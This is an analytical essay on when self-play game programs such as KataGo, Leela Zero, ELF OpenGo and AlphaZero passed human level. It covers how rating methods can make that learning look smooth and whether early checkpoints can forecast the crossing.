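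These levels are Wu's judgement, and the paper has no matches against people to support them. The finished network's strength is better supported. It won between 60% and 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo's final network, under different limits on search and time. That network was stronger than the prototype, which had beaten the professionals 20–0. These comparisons are all direct, but the professionals faced a program with at least five times as much search as ELF had in the KataGo matches.

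According to the project history, the final 20-block network from KataGo's June run was about as strong as Leela Zero's network 200 with equal search, and the best 15-block network was roughly as strong as network 150. This supports the claim that KataGo had passed network 130, and so was probably superhuman, by day 7.5.

The third run trained for 157 days between December 2019 and June 2020, on up to about 46 GPUs. It passed the final strength of the June 2019 run in 12 to 14 days. At day 7.5 it was 185 points ahead of that run in a shared pool of test games, so it too was superhuman by then if Wu's estimate is right. KataGo used no outside data for the first 117 days. Some experiments in the last 40 days did, with mixed results, long after the program had passed human level.

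### KataGo's distributed run

Volunteers have continued KataGo's training in a public run since 28 November 2020. This run started from the end of the third private run, so KataGo was already far above human level on the first day and did not pass that level during the public run.

By mid-November 2026 the run had collected 106 million training games from 1,520 contributors and produced 958 networks, according to KataGo's training site. In the latest week, 62 people contributed about 408,000 games. The project switched to generating games with 60-block networks in January 2022 and adopted newer designs in 2023 and 2024. In August 2026 it began to switch to transformers, the type of network that large language models use. The latest network was the highest-rated, but the developers thought training problems were still limiting the transformers' strength.

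The public rating graph is based on more than 2.1 million games between KataGo networks. The project pairs many different networks so that a new one can't gain points just by exploiting its predecessor, but it warns that the ratings may still be mildly inflated. The ratings also compare networks at equal search, which favours large, slow ones. Since April 2026, some of the training games have come from a large network that outside contributors trained partly on their own data. The graph is therefore a good record of progress in public Go programs, but not the training curve of a single unchanged method.

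### Leela Chess Zero and Minigo

We can roughly date when Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that adapted Leela Zero's code to chess, reached grandmaster level, but not when it passed the best humans. It began generating games in late February 2018. After 4.6 million games, Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero* put its strength at about 2500 on the international rating scale, which is the rating a player must reach for the grandmaster title but more than 300 points below Magnus Carlsen. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports that it then conceded only 4 out of 44 points to Tang.

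The project's public graph can't be used to find the missing date. Chess programmers in the forum thread *LCZero* called the graph completely useless, and even broken, because of how the project calculated it. One asked whether testing the program oneself was the only way to know its strength.

Minigo, an open Go program from Google's TensorFlow team, provides even less information about timing. Tian and colleagues list it among several programs that perform similarly to Leela Zero, which indicates its approximate level but not when in training it reached that level.

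### How firm the dates are

For the three main Go projects, the strength of particular networks is much better established than the day a run passed the best humans.

| Run | Firmly known | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, prototype | Beat four top-30 professionals 20–0 | Nothing about timing, for lack of a training record |
| ELF OpenGo, main run | Level with the prototype after about 1 million of 1.5 million steps | Superhuman by about day 9, and very probably by day 11 |
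| Leela Zero | Had beaten professionals after four months | Passed the best humans in about May 2018, after roughly six months |
| KataGo, June 2019 | Stronger than ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days | Strong professional by day 1.75; passed the best humans at about day 3.5, and by day 7.5 at the latest |

The estimates for Leela Zero and KataGo both depend on the judgement that Leela Zero's network 130 was about as strong as the best humans. If that network was 200 points weaker than they were, both crossings came later. KataGo's would move by only a day or two, because its June run gained about 800 points between day 1.75 and day 7.5, or 140 a day on average. Leela Zero's would move by several weeks. When Vargo replayed its network of 14 May 2018 against that of 18 April, the newer one won 78–22, a gain of about 220 points in 26 days. Leela Zero's crossing would then fall in late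 May, at about the time Pascutto said he was sure it had happened.

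## How the rating method can make learning look smooth

A self-play Elo tends to rise through most of a training run, partly because the program is improving and partly because the rating adds up many small comparisons between checkpoints close together in training. The errors in that sum mostly push the rating upwards. Tests against a fixed outside opponent avoid this problem. Facebook published both kinds of measurement for ELF OpenGo, and the curve from the outside tests looks much rougher than the self-play curve.

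### Adding up small wins

The simplest self-play Elo is a chain. Each checkpoint plays a match against the one before it, and its rating is the earlier checkpoint's rating plus the lead implied by the score. A 55% score implies a lead of 35 points, so ten such match results in a row add up to 349 points. By the Elo formula, the last checkpoint should then score 88% against the first, but the chain doesn't include that match. If the last checkpoint played the first and scored only 75%, its real lead would be 191 points, but the chain would still show 349.

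Tian and colleagues give two reasons to consider such a rating inflated. It rises whenever a checkpoint beats its immediate predecessor, even if that checkpoint has become worse against older ones. The total also tends to be higher when more pairs of checkpoints are compared between the same start and end.

Neither problem would arise if leads added up, as Elo assumes. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that in real games they often don't. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A's lead over C may not equal the sum of the other two leads. A chain then still puts the checkpoints in the right order, but the distances between them are wrong.

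### What gating adds

Gating makes training itself steadier, because checkpoints that fail the test aren't used to generate games. It can also make progress look larger than it is, since a checkpoint may pass by luck.

AlphaGo Zero's gate required a new checkpoint to win more than 55% of 400 games, or at least 221. Silver and colleagues chose this margin to avoid promoting networks on noise alone. Wu set a much lower threshold for KataGo, 100 wins in 200 games. The table shows how often a checkpoint would pass each test, assuming independent games.

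| True strength compared with the current network | Passes AlphaGo Zero's gate | Passes KataGo's gate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points weaker | About 0.01% | 12% |
| Equal | 2% | 53% |
| 20 points stronger | 18% | 81% |
| 35 points stronger | 48% | 93% |

AlphaGo Zero's gate almost never accepted a weaker network, but it also rejected most networks that were only slightly stronger. KataGo's gate accepted most slightly stronger networks and some slightly weaker ones.

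If AlphaGo Zero had produced 100 checkpoints exactly as strong as the current network, about two would have passed by chance, each scoring above 55%. A rating calculated by chaining those winning matches would have risen by at least 70 points, although the program had not improved.

Leela Zero's record suggests that this effect can be large. Its gate was also about 55%, so each promotion nominally added around 35 Elo points, but volunteers measured gains of about 5 points for the later networks. This difference helps explain how the project's self-play Elo could climb above 12,000.

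ELF OpenGo started with a gate and then dropped it, as AlphaZero had done, which let it produce games more than five times as fast. In a small experiment, Tian and colleagues trained two 5-block networks for 12 hours each, one by AlphaGo Zero's procedure and one by AlphaZero's. The AlphaZero version won their match 100–0. Most of that advantage probably came from not having to stop and wait, since a gate can take little compute. KataGo's needed only 2 of its 28 GPUs.

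A graph of a gated run may show every checkpoint or only those that passed, and the published curves differ in this respect.

| Curve | Checkpoints shown | Games behind the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | "Each iteration", probably including rejected checkpoints | Between iterations, and against anchored outside programs |
| AlphaZero | Iterations of an ungated run | Between iterations, and against one anchored program |
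| ELF OpenGo | Every 25,000th or 50,000th step of an ungated run | Between neighbours, between all pairs, and against fixed opponents |
| Leela Zero, in Wu's comparison | About every fifth promoted network | Against other Leela Zero networks, KataGo and ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo, June 2019 | A sample from the run; Wu doesn't specify whether it includes failed candidates | Against Leela Zero networks |

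The entry for AlphaGo Zero is an inference from the paper's notation. Silver and colleagues use one symbol for each network that training produces and another for the best network so far, and the caption of the training curve uses the first. They don't say outright that the curve includes rejected checkpoints.

Averaging the network's weights also smooths KataGo's curve. Wu saved the weights at regular intervals and made each candidate from an average of recent copies, in which the newest counted most. This reduces fluctuations in the program's actual strength, whereas leaving failed candidates off a graph would affect only how the curve looks.

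### When strength goes in circles

A chain can go wrong more seriously in non-transitive games, where the players have no clear order. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each option beats one option and loses to another. Elo gives all three the same rating, so it wrongly predicts an even result for every pairing.

Strong Go programs can form the same kind of circle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined two versions of the first AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The value version of AlphaGo used a network that evaluates positions, and the policy version used a network that suggests moves.

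| Pairing | Score Elo predicts for the first program | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 41% | 70% |
| Policy version against Zen | 67% | 100% |
| Zen against value version | 42% | 60% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues also tried a rating that gives each program two extra numbers to describe its style. It predicted the right winner in all three, with win probabilities of 72%, 98% and 55%.

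Suppose these programs were successive checkpoints of one run, starting with the value version. Zen beats the value version 60–40, which adds 70 points to the rating. The policy version then beats Zen in every game. A perfect score has no finite rating, so we count it as 95%, which adds 512 points. Finally, the value version beats the policy version 70–30, which adds another 147. The rating has risen by 729 points in total, although the run ends with the same program it started with.

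A real training run is unlikely to go in a full circle, because each new network learns from the games of many earlier ones. ELF OpenGo's training pool typically contained games from more than 25 networks. A partial circle is more plausible, in which the program gets better at beating its recent versions but slightly worse at something else.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that circles also appear in records of human chess, the game for which Elo was designed. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the most circles among players of middling strength and fewer towards the top and bottom, a pattern shaped like a spinning top. If self-play programs follow the same pattern, a chain of ratings is least reliable in the middle of a run, where the curve is often climbing towards human level.

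### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a way to rate players without assuming a clear order. The method finds a mix of players, defined by how often each one plays, that no other mix can beat on average. It then rates each player by its average result against that mix, in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). If several mixes qualify, it uses the most evenly spread one.

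When the players do have a clear order, the unbeatable team consists only of the best player. That player rates zero, and everyone else has a negative rating equal to their result against that player.

Nash averaging is more useful when players beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, which is a lead of about 800 Elo points. The unbeatable mix is one third of each, and all three rate zero. A plain average of each player's leads gives the same answer. Suppose an exact copy of C then joins the pool. A now beats one player and loses to two, so its average falls to −200. B beats two and loses to one, so its average rises to +200. B now appears to be 400 points better than A, even though A wins 99% of their games. Nash averaging splits C's third between the two copies and still rates every player at zero.

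Successive checkpoints in a training run often play almost alike, especially after the curve flattens. Their ratings can therefore depend on how many checkpoints from each stage of training are in the pool.

Nash averaging also has drawbacks. Its ratings are based only on the players included, so a weakness that none of them can exploit has no effect. A small change in the results can abruptly change the unbeatable mix, and a player's results against anyone outside the mix don't count toward its rating.

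### ELF OpenGo measured three ways

Tian and colleagues rated ELF OpenGo's main run with two chains, one using every 25,000th training step and the other every 50,000th. Both chains rise fairly consistently, but the one with closer spacing rises higher. They cover the same run and end with the same network, so a difference in playing strength can't explain the gap.

The error may not lie entirely in the closer chain. Early in training, a network can win every game against one from 50,000 steps earlier, and that result can't distinguish a lead of 800 points from one of 1,600. A chain with wide spacing may therefore underestimate the early gains. Either way, a run's measured gain depends on how often someone tests it.

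The third rating used Nash averaging on a tournament in which the networks from every 50,000th step all played each other. About 30 networks gave some 435 pairings, compared with 29 in the chain. This rating shows several losses of skill, the clearest between 300,000 and 400,000 steps. The chain rating does not show them, although it uses the same networks. The networks from that period were competitive with those saved just before and after them but did worse against the strongest networks of the run.

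That loss came well before the first cut in the learning rate, at 500,000 steps, so the schedule didn't cause it. It also came before the run caught up with the prototype that had beaten the four professionals. A forecaster following the self-play Elo would have seen steady progress while the program was getting worse by a more demanding measure.

Tian and colleagues also tested the run against three fixed opponents (the full prototype and its two weaker versions). The win rate against each of them, even the weakest, trends upwards but swings widely from one test to the next.

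Cutting the learning rate did not shrink the swings, though they had expected it to, because each training step then changes the network less. When they continued training to 2 million steps with a further tenfold cut, the program barely improved and training became unstable. They suggest that successive networks had become nearly identical, so their games lacked variety, and that a larger pool of stored games might help.

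Some of the swing must be due to chance. In a 100-game match between equal players, one side will score below 40% or above 60% about 4% of the time. Chance becomes a weaker explanation as the opponent gets easier, because the results of a lopsided match vary less. Against the weakest opponent, a fall from 95% to 80% would mean a loss of about 270 rating points, so large swings late in the run are hard to explain by chance.

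The three opponents all came from training the same prototype, so they may share weaknesses. A network that was bad at exploiting them would do worse against all three without necessarily being worse at Go. Still, the fluctuations and the Nash ratings together are good evidence that ELF OpenGo's progress was less steady than its self-play Elo suggests.

### From a steady rating to a sudden jump

Win rates can have the opposite effect and make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points every day while its opponent stays the same.

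| Day | Rating compared with opponent | Expected score | Change since the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | |
| 1 | −300 | 15% | +6 |
| 2 | −200 | 24% | +9 |
| 3 | −100 | 36% | +12 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | +14 |
| 5 | +100 | 64% | +14 |
| 6 | +200 | 76% | +12 |
| 7 | +300 | 85% | +9 |
| 8 | +400 | 91% | +6 |

The rating rises in a straight line while the win rate follows an S-shaped curve. In the four days before the table begins, the program would have climbed from −800 to −400, raising its expected score only from 1% to 9%. From day 2 to day 6, the same 400-point gain raises its expected score from 24% to 76%.

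A graph of KataGo's wins against ELF OpenGo during its June 2019 run would be misleading, because the period of slower improvement would look like the breakthrough. Wu's ratings set ELF OpenGo's final network at about zero. KataGo's best 6-block network, from day 0.75, was rated −1,276, which gives it an expected score of 0.06% against ELF OpenGo. The best 15-block network, from day 7.5, was rated −329 (13%), and the final network, from day 19, was rated +76 (61%). KataGo gained 947 points in the first interval and 405 in the second, which was also longer, but its expected score rose by about 13 percentage points in the first and 48 in the second.

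The S-curve also affects how large a fluctuation looks. A 50-point gain raises the win rate by 7 percentage points near an even score, but by only 2 percentage points for a program 400 points ahead. ELF OpenGo's tests against the full prototype therefore show changes in strength most clearly around the time ELF OpenGo caught up with it, and part of the roughness in the results comes from the win-rate scale.

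In chess, draws make both gains and setbacks look smaller. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 games against Stockfish that weren't drawn, or 96%, but with draws included, its lead was only about 50 rating points. Without draws, a 96% score would mean a lead of about 565 points. Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If that is true, even a perfect player could gain only a limited number of points over an opponent that rarely loses. The flattening of AlphaZero's chess curve near Stockfish's level may therefore be partly due to the rating scale, and a dip there would also look smaller than it would in Go.

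### Were DeepMind's runs smoother?

ELF OpenGo's fluctuations cast some doubt on DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, but DeepMind's curves are more trustworthy than ratings based only on games between each network and its predecessor. Silver and colleagues held a tournament between AlphaZero networks from different stages of training, in addition to the games against outside programs. All the results count towards the ratings, so a network that beat its predecessor but did badly against older networks or the outside program would lose rating points.

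Each of AlphaZero's curves includes only one outside program for comparison, which leaves some room for error. That program fixes the scale around its own level, so the point where AlphaZero passes it is fairly reliable, but games between checkpoints determine most of the rest of the curve. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) had a better reference point in Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. An existing program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and the paper sets that program's rating at zero. No perfect player exists for full-size Go, chess or shogi.

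DeepMind's training may also have been steadier than that of Facebook's ELF OpenGo. AlphaGo Zero's gate kept weak networks from generating games. AlphaZero had no gate, but its two Go runs played about 30 and 200 new games per training step, compared with about 13 for ELF OpenGo. Tian and colleagues found that a ratio well below 10 harmed training, probably because the network memorised the games it had. AlphaZero also averaged each step over twice as many positions as ELF OpenGo. AlphaGo Zero played only 7 games per step, though rotating and reflecting the board positions made up for some of that.

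Early in training, ELF OpenGo had a problem that DeepMind doesn't report. The network overestimated White's chances, so it resigned too soon when playing Black, and the stored games became less varied. Facebook's system corrected this by drawing equally on games won by each side. So some of the roughness may come from ELF OpenGo's set-up rather than the method.

The strongest evidence that AlphaZero's learning really was smooth is that it performed similarly in all its independent runs, according to the journal article. If the runs had fluctuated as much as ELF OpenGo did, their strength at any given step should have differed noticeably. This argument is weaker if the runs were similar only at the end of training.

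Moderate fluctuations in strength would barely show on DeepMind's graphs. AlphaGo Zero's curve covers more than 4,000 Elo points, so a 100-point drop would take up less than 2.5% of its height. On a graph of win rate against an equal opponent, the same drop would take up 14% of the height, because the expected score would fall from 50% to about 36%. This difference in scale alone could explain much of the visual contrast between DeepMind's smooth curves and ELF OpenGo's jagged ones.

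DeepMind's runs were probably steadier than ELF OpenGo's. DeepMind's curves rule out long collapses of several hundred points, but not shorter dips of 50 or 100 points, which could matter for dating when a program passed a given level. The journal article gives four hours as the time when AlphaZero "first outperformed" Stockfish, but a program whose strength fluctuates can pass an opponent and fall behind again. AlphaZero finished its chess run only 50 to 100 points ahead, so a small dip after the four-hour mark could have put Stockfish back in front for a while.

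## Could early checkpoints have predicted the crossing?

Two days into KataGo's June 2019 run, a forecaster who assumed that each doubling of training time adds the same number of rating points could have predicted to within about a factor of two when the program would pass ELF OpenGo. A straight line through the same ratings would have put the crossing before day 4, but it came after day 7.5, so the forecaster also needed to know which kind of curve to fit.

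### What the forecaster needs

Forecasting a crossing requires ratings on a scale that includes the target opponent. Early in a run, even a long match against the target itself gives a poor estimate of the gap, because the network loses almost every game. KataGo's best network from day 0.75, for example, would have won about 6 games in 10,000 against ELF OpenGo's final network. Wu therefore used Leela Zero networks of many strengths as intermediate opponents. The test system chose pairings with a frequency proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of winning. That product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0006 for the early KataGo network against ELF OpenGo, so most games were between opponents of similar strength.

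The forecaster also has to choose the form of the curve in advance. Any curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the form is right. Extra checkpoints help less than independent measurements would, because neighbouring checkpoints are so alike. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), which trained language models to look further and further ahead, found a correlation above 0.8 between the errors of its fitted curves at neighbouring points. It therefore fitted both a power law and a curve that levels off at a ceiling to the first 70% of the points, then checked them against the rest.

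Finally, the run's settings have to stay the same, or change in ways whose effects the forecaster can estimate. All the main Go runs changed some settings during training. DeepMind and Facebook reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight change), and Leela Zero and KataGo also moved to larger networks.

### A backtest on KataGo

On Wu's scale, where ELF OpenGo's final network is at about zero, KataGo's strongest network of each size rated −1,276 at day 0.75, −850 at day 1.75, −329 at day 7.5 and +76 at day 19. Wu did not publish a forecast. The predictions below are a new calculation of the last two ratings from the first two.

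KataGo gained 426 points in the day between its first two ratings. At that rate, its rating would reach −850 + 5.75 × 426, or about +1,600, by day 7.5.

The alternative is a line in the logarithm of time, which adds the same number of points each time the training time doubles. From day 0.75 to day 1.75 is 1.22 doublings, so the gain is 348.5 points per doubling:

$$R(t) = -850 + 348.5\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{t}{1.75}\right)$$

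Day 7.5 is another 2.10 doublings away, which gives −118.

| | Rating at day 7.5 | Rating at day 19 | Passes ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | −329 | +76 | Between days 7.5 and 19 |
| Straight line in days | About +1,600 | About +6,500 | Day 3.7 |
| Line in log-days | −118 | +349 | Day 9.5 |

At day 7.5 the straight line is too high by about 1,900 points and the logarithmic one by about 210. An error of 210 points is still large, because a player rated 210 points above an opponent wins 77% of the time.

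The same straight-line extrapolation would have overestimated AlphaGo Zero's final rating. The program gained more than 3,700 points in its first 36 hours. At that rate it would have passed 7,400 after another 36 hours, but it finished at about 4,350.

The form of the curve matters much less for predicting the crossing with human level. KataGo's June run probably reached the level of Leela Zero's network 130, the rough marker for the best humans, at about day 3.5. Interpolating between Wu's ratings on a logarithmic scale puts KataGo at about −600 on that day. The straight line reaches −600 on day 2.3 and the logarithmic one on day 2.9, so both are early by about a day or less. The target was only one doubling beyond the last checkpoint, so the curve could not bend much before reaching it.

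That test is slightly circular, because the −600 figure comes from the later part of the run. A forecaster in 2019 could have avoided this by rating network 130 directly, since it was public. The bigger uncertainty is still whether network 130 matched the best humans.

The backtest is also fragile because it depends on only two ratings. If the gap between them were wrong by 40 points, the prediction for day 7.5 would move by 69 points on the logarithmic line and by 230 on the straight one. And the logarithmic form was easy to choose after seeing the whole curve.

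A third rating does not settle the form. A curve that levels off exponentially can pass exactly through KataGo's first three ratings:

$$R(t) = -310 - 1{,}494\,e^{-t/1.72}$$

This curve's ceiling is −310, so it predicts that KataGo would never catch ELF OpenGo, and its forecast for day 19 is nearly 400 points too low. The best logarithmic line through the same three ratings fits them less well, missing by up to 50 points, but it predicts +66 for day 19, only 10 points below the actual rating.

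The exponential curve may have been accurate for the 15-block network. The day-7.5 rating shows only how strong that network had become, and −310 is a plausible limit for it. Wu then replaced it with a 20-block network, and a curve fitted to the first three ratings could not account for that change.

### Counting compute instead of days

KataGo used 16 GPUs for self-play in the first two days and 24 afterwards. The extra hardware should have lifted it above the logarithmic forecast based on training days, but it ended below that forecast. Basing the forecast on GPU-days instead would raise it and make the error larger.

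Another measure is the number of network evaluations, weighted by network size. Wu treated the compute for one evaluation as proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so a 6-block evaluation takes about 4% as much compute as a 20-block one. KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its moves, and only those moves became training positions. Each training position therefore took about 900 evaluations at first, and about 1,600 after Wu increased the search on day 2. Multiplying these numbers by the positions generated in each stage gives a ratio of 1 : 5 : 71 : 256 for the cumulative compute at the four ratings.

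The table repeats the two-point forecast with a logarithmic line on each of the three axes.

| Axis | Predicted at day 7.5 | Error | Predicted at day 19 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | −118 | 211 | +349 | 273 |
| GPU-days of self-play | +39 | 368 | +535 | 459 |
| Estimated evaluations | −165 | 164 | +170 | 94 |

Evaluations give the best forecast, but their advantage is partly an artifact of how they were counted. The estimate leaves out evaluations that the search reused from one move to the next. If it also left out the increase in search on day 2, the errors would fall to 28 and 52 points, although the count would be less accurate. Four ratings are too few to show which axis is best, but they rule out a straight line in compute, which predicts about +5,900 for day 7.5.

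### When the settings change

A cut in the learning rate can separate two runs that looked alike until then. In *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, Wu, Wei and Wu (2020; not KataGo's David Wu) trained eight small networks on 9×9 Go with different settings. Two of the runs had identical settings for the first 100 rounds of training, after which one cut its learning rate tenfold. For the next 50 rounds, that run won around 60% or more of its games against every other run, while the other fell behind. There was only one run of each kind, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, no forecast based on the first 100 rounds could have distinguished the two runs without their learning-rate schedules.

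KataGo's last stage may show the same effect. Wu cut the learning rate tenfold at day 17.5 to get the most out of the final network. KataGo gained 348 points per doubling of time in the first interval between ratings, 248 in the next and 302 in the last. Either the cut or the larger network could explain the recovery, because both changes came between the same two ratings.

In ELF OpenGo's main run, the learning-rate schedule could have misled a forecaster in the other direction. Facebook cut the rate every 500,000 steps, but Tian and colleagues judged that half as many steps would have been enough. If so, the program improved little in the second half of each stage, and someone watching at step 450,000 could have mistaken that stage's limit for the limit of the whole run.

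Enlarging the network can also produce a jump. In one of Wu's two-day tests of KataGo's methods, every move got the same search of 600 simulations. This run produced fewer games, and its strength jumped when a larger network took over, so its earlier rating was a poor predictor of how well the method could play. Wu suspects that the small network had memorised its limited supply of games early on and never fully recovered.

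Wu reports no such problem in the main run. Training each larger network before it started generating games avoided the drop that an untrained network would have caused. Leela Zero's volunteers saw no initial gain when they moved to 20 blocks, so a forecaster can't add a fixed gain for each increase in size.

Early results also don't reliably predict which of two methods will end up stronger. In Wu's two-day tests, removing any one of three general improvements to the method made little difference at first but more later. One was global pooling, which lets the network consider the whole board at once. The run without it finished 176 points behind. A comparison after a few hours could have led Wu to discard a technique that gave one of the largest gains.

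### False ceilings

A flat training curve shows that the current settings have stopped producing gains, but other settings may still work. Wu and colleagues trained a program for full-size Go, with a network comparable to ELF OpenGo's, until it stopped improving. At that point it won about 47% of its games against ELF OpenGo. They then used population-based training, which adjusts the settings while training continues, and its win rate rose to as much as 74%. That moved the program from about 20 Elo points behind ELF OpenGo to about 180 ahead.

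The method trains 16 copies of the network at once. They play each other, and every copy learns from all the games. Two settings can vary between copies, the learning rate and the weight of the game result in the loss function. After each round, the three weakest copies take over the network weights and settings of the three strongest. The copied settings are then multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2, so that the population keeps trying new values.

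Using 16 different opponents changed more than the settings, because it also made the games more varied. The gain was measured only against ELF OpenGo, so some of it may come from a style that happens to suit that opponent. Even so, a forecaster who took 47% as the program's limit would have underestimated it by about 200 points.

ELF OpenGo's plateau continued even when Facebook extended the run and cut the learning rate once more. A forecaster usually can't tell from a flat curve whether a change in training would make it rise again until someone tries one.

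### Would the same recipe give the same curve?

One training run can be used to forecast another only if repeated runs behave alike. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero's independent runs did, but the main text of their journal article doesn't give the number of runs or the spread between them.

A small spread in strength can still mean a large spread in crossing times. AlphaZero finished its chess run 50 to 100 points above Stockfish, five hours after passing it, so it was gaining perhaps 10 to 20 points an hour. A repeat run that was 50 points weaker throughout would have passed Stockfish two and a half to five hours later, which could more than double the four hours AlphaZero took. In shogi, AlphaZero gained about 400 points in the ten hours after it passed Elmo, so being 50 points weaker would have delayed the crossing by little more than an hour.

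MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has a more detailed training record. It uses a similar search but learns its own model of how the game works, and it also plays Atari games. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports ten training runs on each of five Atari games.

| Atari game | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean |
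|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 210,060 | 15,521 | 7% |
| Breakout | 747 | 230 | 31% |
| Seaquest | 806,234 | 330,129 | 41% |
| Gravitar | 10,339 | 4,790 | 46% |
| Q*bert | 237,394 | 193,266 | 81% |

One run is a good guide to the next in Ms. Pac-Man but nearly useless in Q\*bert. These figures don't transfer directly to Go or chess, because MuZero played the Atari games without an opponent and Atari scores have no fixed relation to skill. A program that finds one high-scoring trick can multiply its score. But the figures do show that a method's repeatability has to be tested separately for each game.

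Before the runs that produced its published Go curves, DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's settings by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to test, and tuned the search on a network from a preliminary run. DeepMind therefore had an earlier run on which to base expectations for the three-day run, while outsiders did not. Forecasting would have been harder at the start of the project, partly because the first settings might have failed.

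AlphaZero's chess and shogi runs are a fairer test of repeatability. DeepMind reused the settings from Go and changed only the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule. The method worked in both games, but took twice as long to pass the best engine in one as in the other.

### Early forecasts in language-model training

Since 2025, several groups have tested early forecasts on another kind of reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts problems with checkable answers and receives a reward for correct ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved, *R*, as a function of training compute, *C*:

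$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the score before training and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The group left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits less stable. For the longest run, the group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000.

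This is strong evidence that some reinforcement-learning runs can be forecast, but the conditions here were favourable. The forecast covered one doubling of compute, whereas the KataGo backtest covered more than three doublings of time. The group had also chosen its training method partly for stability, and some of the alternatives became unstable in longer runs. Measurement noise was low because each score came from 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems.

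Even then, the time of a crossing can be much less certain than the final score. Solving the formula for the compute at which a run reaches a target *R*\* gives

$$C^* = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{R^*-R_0}{A-R^*}\right)^{1/B}$$

When the target is close to the ceiling, *A* − *R*\* is close to zero, so a small error in *A* greatly changes the predicted compute needed to reach the target. Three repeated runs by Khatri and colleagues gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02 either way. In an invented example, a run starts at 0.20, with a ceiling of 0.61, *B* = 2 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 0.50 after about 3,300 GPU-hours, and changing the ceiling by 0.02 either way gives a range of 3,000 to 3,700. It reaches 0.58 after about 7,100, but the same changes give a range of 5,500 to 12,300. AlphaZero's crossing with Stockfish was like the 0.58 case, since the chess curve had almost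 levelled off.

The group also found that training on smaller batches of problems, or with shorter answers, looked better at first but ended at a lower level. A forecaster therefore has to compare the fitted ceilings, because the method with the higher current score can end up worse.

Other tests used a shorter early stretch. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), curves fitted to the first 30% of training steps closely matched the rest. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) predicted the weights of later checkpoints from early training, such as the first 15% of steps. This worked because the weights moved in nearly a straight line. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also tested whether earlier parts of a run can predict a model's later weights and outputs. The language models in these papers were already well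 trained when reinforcement learning began. A Go network that starts from random weights has much further to go, so there is less reason to expect its weights to move in a straight line.

The widest test was less encouraging. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 682 real training runs from many projects and tested how well forecasting programs could predict each one from its first 20%. It scored a perfect prediction as 1 and one no better than repeating the last observed value as 0. The best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 on the smooth loss curves of ordinary language-model training, but only 0.13 on the reward curves of reinforcement learning. The best language model, which could also read the run's settings and code, scored 0.43.

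By the same measure, the logarithmic forecast for KataGo scores about 0.67 and the straight line about −4.8. The comparison favors the logarithmic forecast, which had the benefit of hindsight. Many reward curves fluctuate around their current level, so it is hard to improve on the last value as a forecast. But KataGo's rating was still climbing steeply at day 1.75, and a forecast that it would stay at −850 would have missed the final rating by 926 points.

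Zhao and colleagues also directly tested how scheduled changes affect early prediction. They trained 72 small language models in which some settings changed only after the first 20% of the run. When two runs differed in a later change to the code, picking the one ahead at 20% identified the eventual winner in 46% of pairs, about as good as a coin toss. Two language models that could read a description of the change got all 36 pairs right. For a self-play run, the equivalent would be to give the forecaster the learning-rate schedule and the planned network sizes along with the early ratings.

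Failures were much harder to predict. With 2% of the planned training left before a failure, the best models rated the failing run more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four. The best curve-fitting method and another numerical forecaster did no better than chance. The curve can still give some warning. In a separate test that allowed false alarms on one in five healthy runs, a model using only statistics of the curve caught 41% of the failures, compared with 36% for language models that could also read the settings and code.

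Averages are easier to predict than single runs. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five AI models as they learned from feedback on 134 tasks. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, fitted to the first 6.5 hours, predicted each model's average score up to hour 12 to within about one point out of 100. Zhao and colleagues found that no method forecast a single run by an AI research agent better than assuming the score would stay at its last value, but that using several runs of the same task together allowed useful forecasts. An Elo rating smooths out lucky wins because it averages over many games, but it still reflects the peculiarities of the one training run it describes.

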